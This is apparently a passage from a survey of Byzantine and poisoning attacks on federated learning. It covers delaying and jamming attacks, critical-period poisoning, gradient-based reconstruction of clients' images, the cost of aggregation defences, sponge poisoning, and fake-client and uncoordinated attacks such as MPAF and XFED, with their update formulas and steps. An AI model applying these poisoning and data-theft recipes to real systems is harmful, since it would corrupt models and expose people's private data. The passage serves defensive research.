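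Consistent targeting again mattered. When the attacker alternated between two clients but still jammed one message from the server per round on average, accuracy was 93.5%. Receiving the global model occasionally was apparently enough to realign each client's model with it. Every run stopped at round 100, so the results don't show how much of the lost accuracy more training would have recovered.

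### Which delaying attacks are Byzantine

The answer depends on who controls the client and whether the definition covers timing as well as the content of an update.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Byzantine in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped, shrunken or noisy updates | Clients | Yes |
| Dropout in DropFL | Upload channels of compromised clients | Yes, if silence counts as a possible update |
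| Adversarial silence | Which sampled clients respond | A special case, with no false values |
| Jamming | The network | No, since the clients follow the procedure |
| Deliberate straggling | Clients | Only if the definition covers timing |

Su and colleagues call silence a special case because the adversary chooses which clients to silence but injects no false values. Even so, they found that existing Byzantine guarantees did not apply, mainly because the affected clients can change every round and the data differs between clients. The journal version, *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, names this threat "client silence attacks".

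Jamming counts as Byzantine only under the broader definition that includes unreliable communication. The server cannot tell a jammed client from a Byzantine client that stays silent, but removing the jammed client punishes the victim. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues observe that researchers have not traditionally treated straggling and dropout as intentional attacks, which may partly explain why so few experiments include an attacker who delays on purpose.

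### How few studies count rounds

DropFL is unusual because it reports how many rounds training takes to reach a fixed accuracy under attack. Shi and Sagduyu stopped training at a fixed round, and Severi and colleagues measured accuracy when they blocked clients' messages. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* derives convergence rates but reports only the best accuracy within 100 rounds, so its results don't show whether a run peaked at round 20 or round 95.

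*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies an attacker that explicitly aims to slow "round-to-accuracy convergence" as well as lower accuracy. In the systems it studies, clients add noise to each report to protect their data, and each report uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. A delay can therefore prevent the model from ever becoming good enough, because clients may run out of budget first.

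The direct evidence on extra rounds therefore comes from a few small tasks, mostly handwritten digits and radio signals, with different definitions of when training is finished. It shows that delay happens but is too limited to estimate how many rounds a typical attack adds. Published accuracy curves could supply some of the missing data, since they show when each run reached a given accuracy.

### Why the timing of an attack matters

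An attacker who keeps a model unchanged for 50 rounds only delays its training, provided the step size does not shrink in that time. The damage may be harder to repair if the model learns badly during those rounds. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) describes earlier experiments in centralised training, in which using blurred images for the first passes over the data lowered final accuracy, however long training continued afterwards. Researchers call such a phase a critical learning period.

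Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*, turned this into an attack. The attacker infers from changes in the gradient norm when the model is in a critical period, and adjusts how many Byzantine clients send harmful updates each round. This increased the damage by up to 6.85 times compared with the same attacks at constant strength, while using fewer malicious updates overall. These experiments concern lost accuracy, but they imply that interference for a limited time can leave an error that extra rounds do not remove.

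*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports the opposite pattern for data poisoning aimed at one class of CIFAR-10. In 200-round runs, poisoning late in training damaged the final model more than poisoning the first 120 rounds and then stopping. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something else, since later honest training overwrote the effect of the early poisoning. Starting too late also failed, because the poison needs several rounds to take effect.

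Both findings may be right, since they concern different kinds of damage. Honest clients can reteach the model one mislabelled class fairly easily, so early poisoning of that kind mostly delays training. General errors in the first rounds may affect the features that all later learning builds on. These studies don't establish a single best time to attack, and an experiment that starts its attack at only one point in training may underestimate the harm.

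### Delay as a way to steal data

An attacker may slow training to learn more about other clients' data. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a single client that tries to reconstruct other clients' private images. Gradients tend to reveal more about individual examples while a model is still poorly trained, so slowing training keeps the clients' data exposed for longer.

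The client needs no access to other clients' updates:

1. It subtracts two successive global models and divides by the step size, which gives the combined gradient.
2. It generates dummy images with a separate, pretrained network and computes the gradients they would produce.
3. It combines these gradients with several guesses at the server's aggregation rule, and adjusts the images until the result matches the real gradient.
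4. It sends a harmful update of its own, to slow the next round of training.

Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server, does not prevent this attack, because the attacker works from the global model that every client receives.

The theorem behind the attack limits the reconstruction error after $k$ rounds. Leaving out constants and the effect of privacy noise, the limit is

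$$\sqrt{k\,\big(f(w_0) - f(w_{k+1})\big)} + e_0$$

where $f(w_0) - f(w_{k+1})$ is how far the loss has fallen and $e_0$ is the error at the start. Slower training keeps the first term small. This is only an upper limit, however, and a lower limit on the error does not prove that the error itself is lower, so the case depends on the experiments.

These simulations used ten clients with skewed data. Sign flipping by the one attacker reduced final accuracy from 81.4% to 48.1% on MNIST and from 72.5% to 46.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Sign flipping, random noise and a backdoor attack all lowered the reconstruction error compared with a client that only listened, and sign flipping tended to lower it most. After ten rounds, the backdoor attacker's error was between 1% and 11% lower than the listener's, depending on the dataset and how the model's parameters were initialised.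 Yue and colleagues did not count the rounds needed to reach a target, so their results show that poisoning and easier reconstruction occurred together but do not separate slower learning from lower final accuracy.

Defences sometimes made the leak worse. Against a client that only eavesdropped, Krum lowered MNIST accuracy from 82.0% to 59.2%, and robust rules made reconstruction easier than plain averaging did. Yue and colleagues suggest reconstruction was easier because the rules slow training and combine fewer clients' updates, so fewer images are mixed together. Noise that clients added for privacy also lowered the reconstruction error during the first 20 rounds. But reconstruction became harder when a rule stopped the attack effectively, as the median did against sign flipping on Fashion-MNIST.

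### Deadlines and asynchronous training

A deadline limits how long a straggler can delay a round. In the earlier example, shortening the deadline from 120 to 40 seconds would cut the average round under attack from 87 seconds to about 36, but the server would also lose every honest client that needs more than 40 seconds.

*DisAgg* (2026), a secure-aggregation system, gives an example in which 100 clients train on CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds and about 10% of them have slow 3G connections. The server can wait for the slow clients, which lengthens the round, or it can raise the protocol's dropout tolerance to 20% and continue without them, which can reduce accuracy. An attacker can exploit such a limit by having Byzantine clients drop out, which uses up the allowance meant for honest clients with poor connections.

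In asynchronous training, the server does not wait for slow clients. When Shuvo and colleagues tested jamming in this setting, it increased the loss instead of the training time, because the other clients kept working while the jammed client contributed less to the model. Limiting the influence of fast attackers, as the Throttle algorithm does, can make the server depend on slow clients again.

*Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of honest clients that reply minutes, hours or even days late, with delays modelled on real applications. Synchronous methods, including FedAvg, struggled to learn from the slowest clients, and so did FedBuff, an asynchronous method in which the server collects several updates before applying them. The paper also introduces two algorithms, one that averages models over time and one that trains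 clients to imitate earlier models. Both improved accuracy for the slowest clients and gave a better trade-off between training time and overall accuracy.

Clients that miss a deadline may also hold unusual data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of medical clients that represent minority populations. Without them, the model could work poorly for those patients. They suggest tracking which clients drop out at crucial stages and giving more weight to under-represented ones, but note that fairness remains hard to guarantee when many clients are missing. An attacker could bias the model by jamming those clients so that they miss the deadline.

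## Measurements of computation and time

Defending against Byzantine clients takes time and computation too, whether or not anyone attacks. For synchronous training, two formulas cover most of the cost:

$$\text{total time} = \text{rounds} \times (\text{client computation} + \text{communication} + \text{aggregation})$$

$$\text{wasted client work} = \text{extra rounds} \times \text{clients per round} \times \text{local work}$$

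In an invented example, 20 clients take part in every round. Each trains for 20 seconds, the messages take 9 seconds and aggregation by averaging takes 1 second, so a round lasts 30 seconds. Training needs 200 rounds without an attack and 400 with one. A defence raises the aggregation time from 1 second to 7, and training under attack then needs 250 rounds.

| Run | Rounds | Length of a round | Total time | Wasted client work |
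|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 200 | 30 s | 100 min | none |
| Averaging, attack | 400 | 30 s | 200 min | 22 hours |
| Defence, no attack | 200 | 36 s | 120 min | none |
| Defence, attack | 250 | 36 s | 150 min | 5.6 hours |

Under attack, the defence saves time only if the run takes fewer than 333 rounds. It saves client work if the run takes fewer than 400, because the longer aggregation happens on the server while the clients are idle.

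*DART* (2025) gives a similar formula for energy, which multiplies the numbers of rounds, participating clients and batches per client by the energy per batch. If each client in the example processes 50 batches per round at 2 joules each, the 200 extra rounds use 400,000 joules, or 20,000 per client, which is roughly a third of a phone battery.

*DART* also estimates training time from the average number of batches per client. This underestimates the time when clients hold different amounts of data, because the server waits for the slowest client. *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025), a comparison of training methods for cybersecurity data, notes that this is typically the client with the most data. In its measurements, each run spent between 4,500 and 5,500 seconds on things other than the clients' own work, mostly coordinating clients, communication and synchronisation in the software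 framework.

### How the cost of aggregation grows

With $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, the server receives $n \cdot d$ numbers per round. Averaging reads each of them once. Norm clipping also computes the length of every update, which adds a constant factor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* that finding the median by sorting the clients' values takes time proportional to $n \log n$ per parameter, while a selection algorithm takes time proportional to $n$ on average.

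Krum costs more because its scores depend on the distance between every pair of updates. Blanchard and colleagues count about $n \cdot d$ operations for the distances from one update to the others, and about $n \log n$ for sorting them. Scoring all $n$ updates therefore takes time of the order of

$$n^2(d + \log n)$$

For a model with a million parameters, the $\log n$ for sorting is negligible.

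Bulyan applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the set's median. Recomputing the distances between updates each time would take a lot of computation. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) computes them once and updates only the scores, so the computation stays on the order of $n^2 d$.

The table compares the number of operations for a million parameters, leaving out constant factors.

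| Rule | Growth | 100 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, norm clipping, median by selection | $n d$ | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Median or trimmed mean by sorting | $d\, n \log n$ | 0.7 billion | 10 billion |
| Krum, Bulyan | $n^2 d$ | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

With ten times as many clients, averaging requires ten times as much computation and Krum requires a hundred times as much. On a hypothetical server that performs 10 billion operations per second, Krum takes 1 second for 100 clients and 100 seconds for 1,000. An extra second would hardly matter in a 30-second round, but an extra 100 seconds would more than quadruple its length.

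Some rules require much more computation. Minimum-diameter averaging checks every group of $n - f$ updates and averages the group whose members lie closest together. With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, there are about 17 trillion groups. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum partly to avoid this computation.

Cryptography can change how aggregation rules rank by computation. *PRoVeFL* (2026) studies robust aggregation on updates that the servers must keep private, with 10 to 200 clients. In that system, the computation for both the trimmed mean and Krum grows with the square of the number of clients, because both compare all pairs of updates. It grows only linearly for FLTrust and for a check on update length. *PRoVeFL* describes Krum's delays as prohibitive for large deployments.

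### Overhead in complete systems

Operation counts cover only the aggregation step, so a rule that needs 50 times as many operations as averaging may barely lengthen the round. The best-known measurements of whole systems date from 2019 and 2020 and come from clusters of computers, not phones, and their percentages apply to the software of that time.

Damaskinos and colleagues added robust aggregation to the machine-learning framework TensorFlow and measured the slowdown with no attack under way. Multi-Krum added 19% to the time and Bulyan added 43%, so the 30-second round in the example above would take about 36 or 43 seconds. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) reports about 32% overhead compared with ordinary TensorFlow for a system that sends more messages but needs no additional communication rounds in normal operation.

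*Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) reports that Byzantine resilience on graphics processors (GPUs) added an overhead of 22% compared with a system that tolerates only crashes. Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation for only 11%. If these shares apply to the 22% figure, the aggregation rule added about 2.4%.

Protection against Byzantine servers, which requires several copies of the server, added 53% more overhead than protection against Byzantine clients alone. The overhead depended more on the number of machines than on the size of the model. GPUs were at least ten times as fast as CPUs, so a percentage measured on one kind of hardware may be a poor guide to the overhead on another.

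Robust aggregation can also save time. Ordinary TensorFlow needs every packet to arrive intact, since a lost or misplaced piece of one gradient can make training diverge. With a robust rule, a damaged gradient is just one more Byzantine update, which the rule can tolerate if there are few enough of them. Damaskinos and colleagues could therefore use a faster but unreliable network protocol, which made their system six times as fast as ordinary TensorFlow in saturated networks.

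More recent measurements also suggest timing more than the aggregation rule. *FL-OA* (2026) proposes a defence in which an outside party audits the updates, and times it on CIFAR-10 with 30 devices per round. On the server, aggregation took about as long with every robust scheme as with averaging, and the audit took less time than Krum's checks. But once device computation and data transmission were included, *FL-OA* and the other scheme with an outside auditor had longer rounds than all the rest, including Krum.

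### Timings of individual defences

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also compares the running times of the defences it tests. They trained LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 parameters, on evenly shuffled MNIST data for 300 rounds of FedSGD and took the mean time per round. The last column of the table converts their ratios into seconds by assuming that averaging takes one millisecond, which is an invented figure.

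| Defence | Cost relative to averaging | Time per round if averaging takes 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust statistics, including Krum, Multi-Krum, median and Bulyan | 15 to 53 times | 0.015 to 0.053 s |
| Auror | 194 times | 0.19 s |
| DnC | 735 times | 0.74 s |
| FoolsGold | 1,634 times | 1.6 s |
| DeepSight | 1,710,000 times | 28.5 min |

Auror clusters the clients' values for each parameter to find suspicious ones. DeepSight clusters the updates by several measures, one of which requires running the clients' models on up to 20,000 random inputs. Judging by the last column, only DeepSight would make a 30-second round impractical. The other defences look slow mainly because averaging a small model takes almost no time by comparison.

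The ratios also show that the growth formulas are a poor guide to running time in a small system. Auror's computation grows with $n \cdot d$, like the median's, yet it took several times as long as Krum, whose computation grows with $n^2 d$. Until the number of clients is large, constant factors and code quality can affect running time more than the growth rate does. FLTrust and FLAME were among the most effective defences in the benchmark and also had comparatively short running times.

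In *Find a Scapegoat*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) report times in seconds for the median, the trimmed mean and their own rule, the angular trimmed mean. This rule computes the angle between every pair of updates, discards the updates with the largest average angles to the others, and averages the rest. They used a fully connected network for Texas100, a set of hospital records. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-20, an image network with about 270,000 parameters.

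| Data and number of clients | Median | Trimmed mean | Angular trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100, 10 clients | 5.26 s | 2.94 s | 0.98 s |
| Texas100, 50 clients | 18.34 s | 20.94 s | 4.69 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | 0.32 s | 0.25 s | 0.30 s |
| CIFAR-10, 50 clients | 0.62 s | 1.73 s | 0.37 s |

Mo and colleagues attribute the speed of their angular rule to less sorting. It sorts one list of clients, whereas the median and the trimmed mean sort the clients' values separately for each of more than 100,000 parameters. The angular rule was clearly faster with 50 clients, but with ten clients the ordinary trimmed mean was slightly faster on all three of their image datasets.

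Going from 10 to 50 clients multiplies the number of pairs by 27, but the angular rule took only 1.3 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 times as long on Texas100. Processors handle the long, regular calculations behind angles and distances efficiently, so the quadratic growth may only show up in running times with many more clients. These timings therefore don't contradict the operation counts for 1,000 clients, but they are a poor basis for estimating running time at that scale.

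### Extra rounds caused by discarding honest updates

A defence can also increase the number of rounds, even if nobody attacks. Averaging 20 equally noisy updates reduces the variance of the noise to a twentieth, while Krum keeps a single update with all its noise. When noise limits progress, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the variance, so training with Krum could take up to 20 times as many rounds as training with averaging. The difference is smaller early in training, when the gradient is large compared with the noise.

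*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proves that a variant called multi-Bulyan can learn at $m/n$ times the speed of averaging, where $m = n - f$ is the number of honest clients. If the server allows for 5 Byzantine clients among 20, the speed is 75% of averaging's and training takes a third more rounds. If it allows for only one, training takes about 5% more rounds.

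The slowdowns from extra rounds and longer rounds multiply. The proof by Damaskinos and colleagues covers Multi-Krum when it averages up to $n - f - 2$ updates, which is 13 of 20 when $f = 5$. If noise limits progress throughout, Multi-Krum needs 308 rounds instead of the 200 in the first example. At 36 seconds per round, the run takes 185 minutes with no attacker, nearly as long as the 200 minutes of the attacked run with averaging. The clients also do 12 more hours of work in total.

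Experiments consistently show the direction of this effect but seldom measure its size. Bareilles and colleagues cite four comparisons in which Multi-Krum was more robust and converged faster than Krum. In the experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, 20 simulated clients trained LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, using a server with a 2.3 GHz Intel Xeon processor and a Titan Xp graphics card, and a 50 megabit per second network connection. The median reached good accuracy in most settings but converged very slowly under some attacks, which a table of final accuracies would not show.

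A defence can also need more communication per step and still finish sooner. The method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) learns how much weight to give each client, and exchanges messages with the clients twice per training step. In the paper's experiments, it reached higher accuracy than competing methods after the same number of exchanges. It may therefore need only slightly more exchanges than other methods to reach a target accuracy, or even fewer.

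More rounds cannot repair all of the harm. Chen and colleagues proved that a server that guards against $\hat f$ Byzantine clients can be left with a lasting error when there are fewer, or none. For any robust rule built for $\hat f$, some set of clients' losses keeps the final loss above its minimum by at least

$$\frac{\hat f\, G^2}{2\mu(n - f - \hat f)}$$

unless the model never moves at all. Here $f$ is the true number of Byzantine clients, $G$ measures data heterogeneity and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss. With 100 honest clients and $G^2 = \mu = 1$, guarding against 10 attackers gives a floor of 0.056, and guarding against 40 gives 0.33. In such a case, the operator pays for the defence with a worse model, and extra computation won't buy back the difference.

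### Repeating a damaged run

If training diverges or an operator discovers a backdoor afterwards, the whole run may be wasted. In the first example, repeating the run would take another 100 minutes and 22 hours of client work. Unless the operator removes the attackers or changes the aggregation rule before the second run, it may fail too.

Saved copies of the model can reduce the work lost to an attack. Suppose the server keeps a copy every 20 rounds, and the operator finds at round 200 that the model's loss began to rise just after round 120. Restarting from round 120 repeats 80 rounds, which takes 40 minutes and about 9 hours of client work. This works only if the operator can tell when the damage began, which is easy when the loss rises. But a backdoor that leaves overall accuracy unchanged may have entered at any point, so the only safe restart may be from the beginning.

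Whether a defence takes less time than occasional retraining depends on how often runs fail. The defence in the first example adds 20 minutes to every run, and repeating a run takes 100 minutes, so the defence saves time if it prevents a repetition in more than one run in five. It saves client work at any failure rate, provided that it doesn't add training rounds. This calculation assumes that the operator notices every damaged model. If damage goes unnoticed, the model isn't retrained and its users are exposed to its errors.

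### The attacker's own computation

In the benchmark, attacks differed greatly in how much computation they required of the attacker. The directed-deviation attack took 97 times as long as normal training because its search runs Krum repeatedly. Attacks that alternate between training the model to make a mistake and training it to avoid detection, such as the one on a picture of a sandal, were also slow, as were Min-Max and Min-Sum. Noise, sign flipping and inner-product manipulation need only simple arithmetic.

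These ratios exaggerate the burden of the attacker's search, because a FedSGD client does very little honest work per round. In FedAvg, honest clients train for longer while the search for a harmful shift takes about the same time, so the ratio falls. Attackers who cooperate can also do the search once and share the result.

An attack's computation time matters most when there is a deadline. If honest training took 20 seconds and the ratio of 97 applied, the attack would take about 32 minutes and miss any reasonable deadline. The attacker would have to use a machine faster than a phone or switch to one of the simple attacks, which often did more damage in the benchmark.

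Mo and colleagues report the attacker's computing time in seconds. Their attack tries to find out whether particular records were in other clients' training data. The attacker sends updates that raise the loss on those records, then checks whether honest training lowers it again. To hide the harmful part of the update, the attacker mixes in gradients from 30 ordinary examples chosen from 300. Trying all combinations would take about $10^{41}$ trials, so the attacker adds one example at a time, which takes fewer than 9,000 trials.

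The attack ran for 4,404 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1,669 seconds on Texas100. An earlier attack with the same aim took 3,673 and 1,105 seconds, so choosing examples more carefully increased the running time by 20% and 51%. Either attack is practical for an attacker with an ordinary computer.

### Sponge poisoning

Some poisoning attacks leave training time unchanged but make the trained neural network use more energy and time for each prediction. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced such an attack that keeps the network's accuracy high.

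The attack exploits a shortcut in specialised chips. Many neurons output zero, and multiplying by zero cannot affect the result, so the chips skip those multiplications. Cinà and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which an average of 44% of operations involved a zero, and skipping them halved energy use in several image networks. If an attacker makes nearly all the neurons active, the chips can skip few operations, and energy use in those networks would roughly double.

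The attacker trains the model to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}(x,y,w) - \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on all the training data $D$, and it keeps predictions accurate. $E$ estimates how many neurons are active, and subtracting it trains the model to activate more of them. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. The second sum covers only a subset $P$ of the examples, which represents an attacker who controls a limited share of the updates. The size of $P$ had a negligible effect on the results.

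Cinà and colleagues conclude that the attack is possible in federated learning, where an attacker may control only a few updates. Their formula restricts the attack to some of the examples, but it doesn't include honest clients whose updates the server averages with the attacker's. The formula alone therefore doesn't show how much averaging or a robust aggregation rule would weaken the attack.

Attacks that slow training make the clients run extra rounds, but the extra computation ends when training does. Sponge poisoning need not add any rounds, but it increases the computation for every prediction as long as the model is in use. It is closer to directional bias, since the attacker pushes the parameters towards a chosen property while the outputs stay correct. Rounds to target and test accuracy would both look normal, so detecting it requires measuring energy use, prediction time or the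 share of active neurons, and comparing the result with a clean model. Reversing the sign of the energy term can repair a poisoned model, but Cinà and colleagues warn that the additional training may be too expensive for most users.

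## Studies under production conditions and evidence from deployed systems

Simulations commonly give the attacker control of 10% to 50% of the clients, in systems of a hundred clients or fewer. A keyboard app may have a billion users, so an attacker would need ten million phones to control even 1% of them. Researchers disagree about how much of the simulated damage would occur at that scale. Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from more simulations, with client numbers and attacker shares meant to resemble those of real systems.

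### Simulations with realistic numbers

The study that started the dispute, which Shejwalkar and colleagues first posted in 2021, tested the largest attacker shares they think a real system would face, 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The server drew a small random sample of clients each round and averaged their updates. The table gives the accuracies from the study's summary of results. Purchase is a set of shopping records with 100 classes.

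| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The data-poisoning attackers trained on large amounts of mislabelled data. The model-poisoning attackers used gradient ascent to make the global model perform worse on ordinary data, then scaled the resulting update to do as much damage as possible under the aggregation rule.

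Robust rules reduced the damage much further. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were attackers. In a 5,000-round test with 0.1% model poisoners, small errors did not build up under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and clipping lost less than five points. Since clipping protected the model about as well as rules that need more computation, Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether production systems need more sophisticated defenses. They also found that limiting how much data each client may train on stops most data poisoning.

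The figures for averaging are less precise than they look. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and on Purchase it is half a client. The paper does not explain how the simulation handled this. It also reports two different sets of losses for FEMNIST. The results section gives about 2% from model poisoning and 5% from data poisoning, while the summary gives ten points from model poisoning and two from data poisoning. The losses under robust rules at 1% don't involve fractions of a client, because 1% is at least ten clients on every dataset.

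### Why one attacker did not ruin the average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client can set the average to any value. Their theorem is compatible with the simulations of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who say their results contradict the belief that one compromised client can stop averaging from converging.

Neither limits on update size nor the attackers' limited knowledge explains the difference. Under averaging, the simulated attackers could multiply their update by up to $10^{20}$, and according to the paper, one such update is enough to poison the model completely. An update that large outweighs the honest ones whatever their values, so the attackers don't need to know them.

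Most of the difference comes from sampling. The lemma describes a round in which the attacker takes part, but most simulated rounds had no attacker. With 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 drawn per round, an attacker appears in about 0.5% of rounds, or two or three times in a run of 500. About 8% of runs would contain no attacker.

The rest comes from how the study measures damage. It compares the highest accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack. If an attacker destroys the model in round 400, the study still counts the accuracy from round 399. A ten-point loss therefore means that the attacked run's best model was ten points less accurate than the clean run's best model, and the attacked run's final model could still be worthless.

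Sampling also gives less protection as rounds get larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that production systems may draw up to 5,000 clients per round, a hundred times as many as in their FEMNIST runs. If 0.01% of clients are attackers, this raises the average number of attackers per round from 0.005 to 0.5.

| Clients per round | Rounds with at least one attacker | Average wait for the first attacker |
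|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 200 rounds |
| 500 | 5% | 21 rounds |
| 5,000 | 39% | 2.5 rounds |

With 5,000 clients per round and no limit on update length, averaging would usually fail within the first few rounds. The study found that drawing more clients made model poisoning worse under averaging, though not under the other rules. With norm clipping, one attacker among 5,000 clients can move the average by at most 1/5,000 of the permitted length. The study therefore supports norm clipping much more strongly than plain averaging.

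In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) object to the claim about averaging for a related reason. They argue that security concerns the worst case, and that a compromised client the server happens to select near the end of training can ruin the final model. In the FEMNIST setting, the chance that an attacker appears in the last ten rounds is about 5%, so a company that trains 20 models a year should expect this about once a year.

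### The price of controlling devices

The attacker shares of 0.01% and 0.1% are based on an argument about cost, supported by surveys and discussions with people who work on federated learning. A model poisoner has to break into each device and keep access to it. Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways: buying phones at about $25 each and removing their protections, renting access to a network of hijacked devices, or compromising a popular app. The attacker must then evade antivirus software and Android's checks for tampered devices, and may also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the real app changes.

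Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords, faking ad clicks or demanding ransoms. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of clients, but would probably also control the server, and the usual defences are designed for an honest server.

This argument is persuasive for the largest systems. At $25 per phone, 25% of a billion clients would cost more than $6 billion, and even 0.01% would cost $2.5 million, not counting engineering. But the cost depends on the number of devices, while the damage depends mostly on their share, so a regional health app or a pilot project with a few thousand users can't rely on the same argument. In a system the size of the FEMNIST simulation, 0.01% is three phones, or $75. One per cent of the 5,000 clients in the Purchase simulation would cost $1,250.

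### Small groups of organisations

Federated systems that link hospitals or banks have between two and about a hundred clients, and all of them usually take part in every round. Sampling therefore doesn't keep an attacker out of any round, and one Byzantine client could control a plain average from the first round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning unlikely there. Either an attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained network and remain in it throughout training, or an organisation would have to breach its contract and risk prosecution. They contrast such a break-in with ordinary data breaches, which are brief and steal information without changing the victim's systems. They did not simulate the threat because they regard it as impractical.

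They did simulate data poisoning by an organisation's own users, such as customers who feed false records to a bank. They spread the compromised users evenly over all the organisations or concentrated them in a few. The poisoning had no noticeable effect in either case, even with plain averaging, because honest users or honest organisations greatly outnumbered the compromised ones.

The argument about model poisoning concerns whether attackers have the motive and opportunity, and gives no reason to expect little damage if an attack happens. It also leaves out accidents. A contract may deter a bank from sending false updates, but it doesn't prevent a software fault from sending them, and the server cannot distinguish the two. Checking the length (norm) of each update takes little computation and would stop the most damaging ones.

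### Fake clients

Creating fake clients may be the easiest way for an attacker to control a large share of clients. The attacker can run them on Android emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer, and one computer can run several at once. Cao and Gong point out that an attacker has full control over an emulated phone, with no antivirus software to evade and no owner to notice. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) treats the use of fake clients as the simplest attack of its kind, requiring the least knowledge and ability.

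Fake clients have no real training data, so they cannot estimate what honest clients will send. MPAF therefore uses only the global model $w_t$ that the server sends out. Before training, the attacker picks a base model $w'$ that performs badly, such as one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

$$\Delta = \lambda(w' - w_t)$$

This update points from the current model to the bad one, $w'$, and $\lambda$ scales its size. If one update in ten is fake and $\lambda = 10$, the fake updates alone would move the model to $w'$ in a single step under plain averaging.

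With 10% fake clients, the attack lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32% under the trimmed mean, even though the server knew exactly how many fake clients there were in each round. Two simpler attacks, sending large random vectors and reversing the last change in the global model, had little effect against such defences. Cao and Gong suspect that the changes these two attacks made to the model cancelled out from round to round. Xie and colleagues later addressed this weakness with PoisonedFL, which also uses fake clients.

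Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded fake clients by assuming that production systems are adequately protected against them. They argue that a provider that lets someone run millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. They cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. The figure is evidence both for and against this assumption, since it shows that platforms can detect fake accounts in enormous numbers but also that people keep creating them.

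The disagreement is therefore about how well identity checks work, which neither side measured. The argument about the price of phones fails if a server accepts any program that uses the right protocol. If the server requires proof from the phone's hardware that the app is genuine, emulators are much less useful and the price of real devices matters again.

### Attackers without coordination or inside knowledge

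Many of the strongest attacks require Byzantine clients to see honest updates or to agree on what to send. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that these requirements can be hard to meet in practice. An attacker that needs the honest updates has to wait for the slowest honest client, and may then miss the deadline for sending its own. Coordinating thousands of phones also creates traffic that a firewall may detect.

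Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an attack that needs neither. Every compromised client runs the same code but never contacts the others. It knows its own data and the global models it has received, and nothing about the aggregation rule. The attack works as follows:

1. The client trains honestly and obtains parameters $w_k$.
2. It looks at how the global model changed over the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median.
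3. The length of the resulting vector, $\mu$, is its estimate of how far an update can stray without looking unusual.
4. It moves its parameters a distance $\mu$ towards zero and submits the result.

In the notation for updates, the client sends

$$\Delta = (w_k - w_t) - \mu\,\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}$$

The formula suggests why the attackers don't need to communicate. All clients start the round from the same global model, so after a little training their parameters still point in almost the same direction. Attackers who shrink their parameters towards zero therefore all push the average the same way. The direction also changes little between rounds, so the pushes don't cancel out.

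One test resembled a large system of phones, with 10,000 clients training on the Purchase dataset and 100 selected each round. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed when 20% of clients were Byzantine, averaged over the last tenth of the rounds. The SignGuard defence filters updates by their length and their share of positive and negative entries.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | XFED | PoisonedFL | MPAF |
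|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 75.1% | 70.7 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Median | 72.4% | 44.7 | 43.2 | 22.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 74.0% | 61.0 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 74.8% | 40.2 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| SignGuard | 74.7% | 72.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| FLAME | 74.3% | 71.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| FLTrust | 74.2% | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

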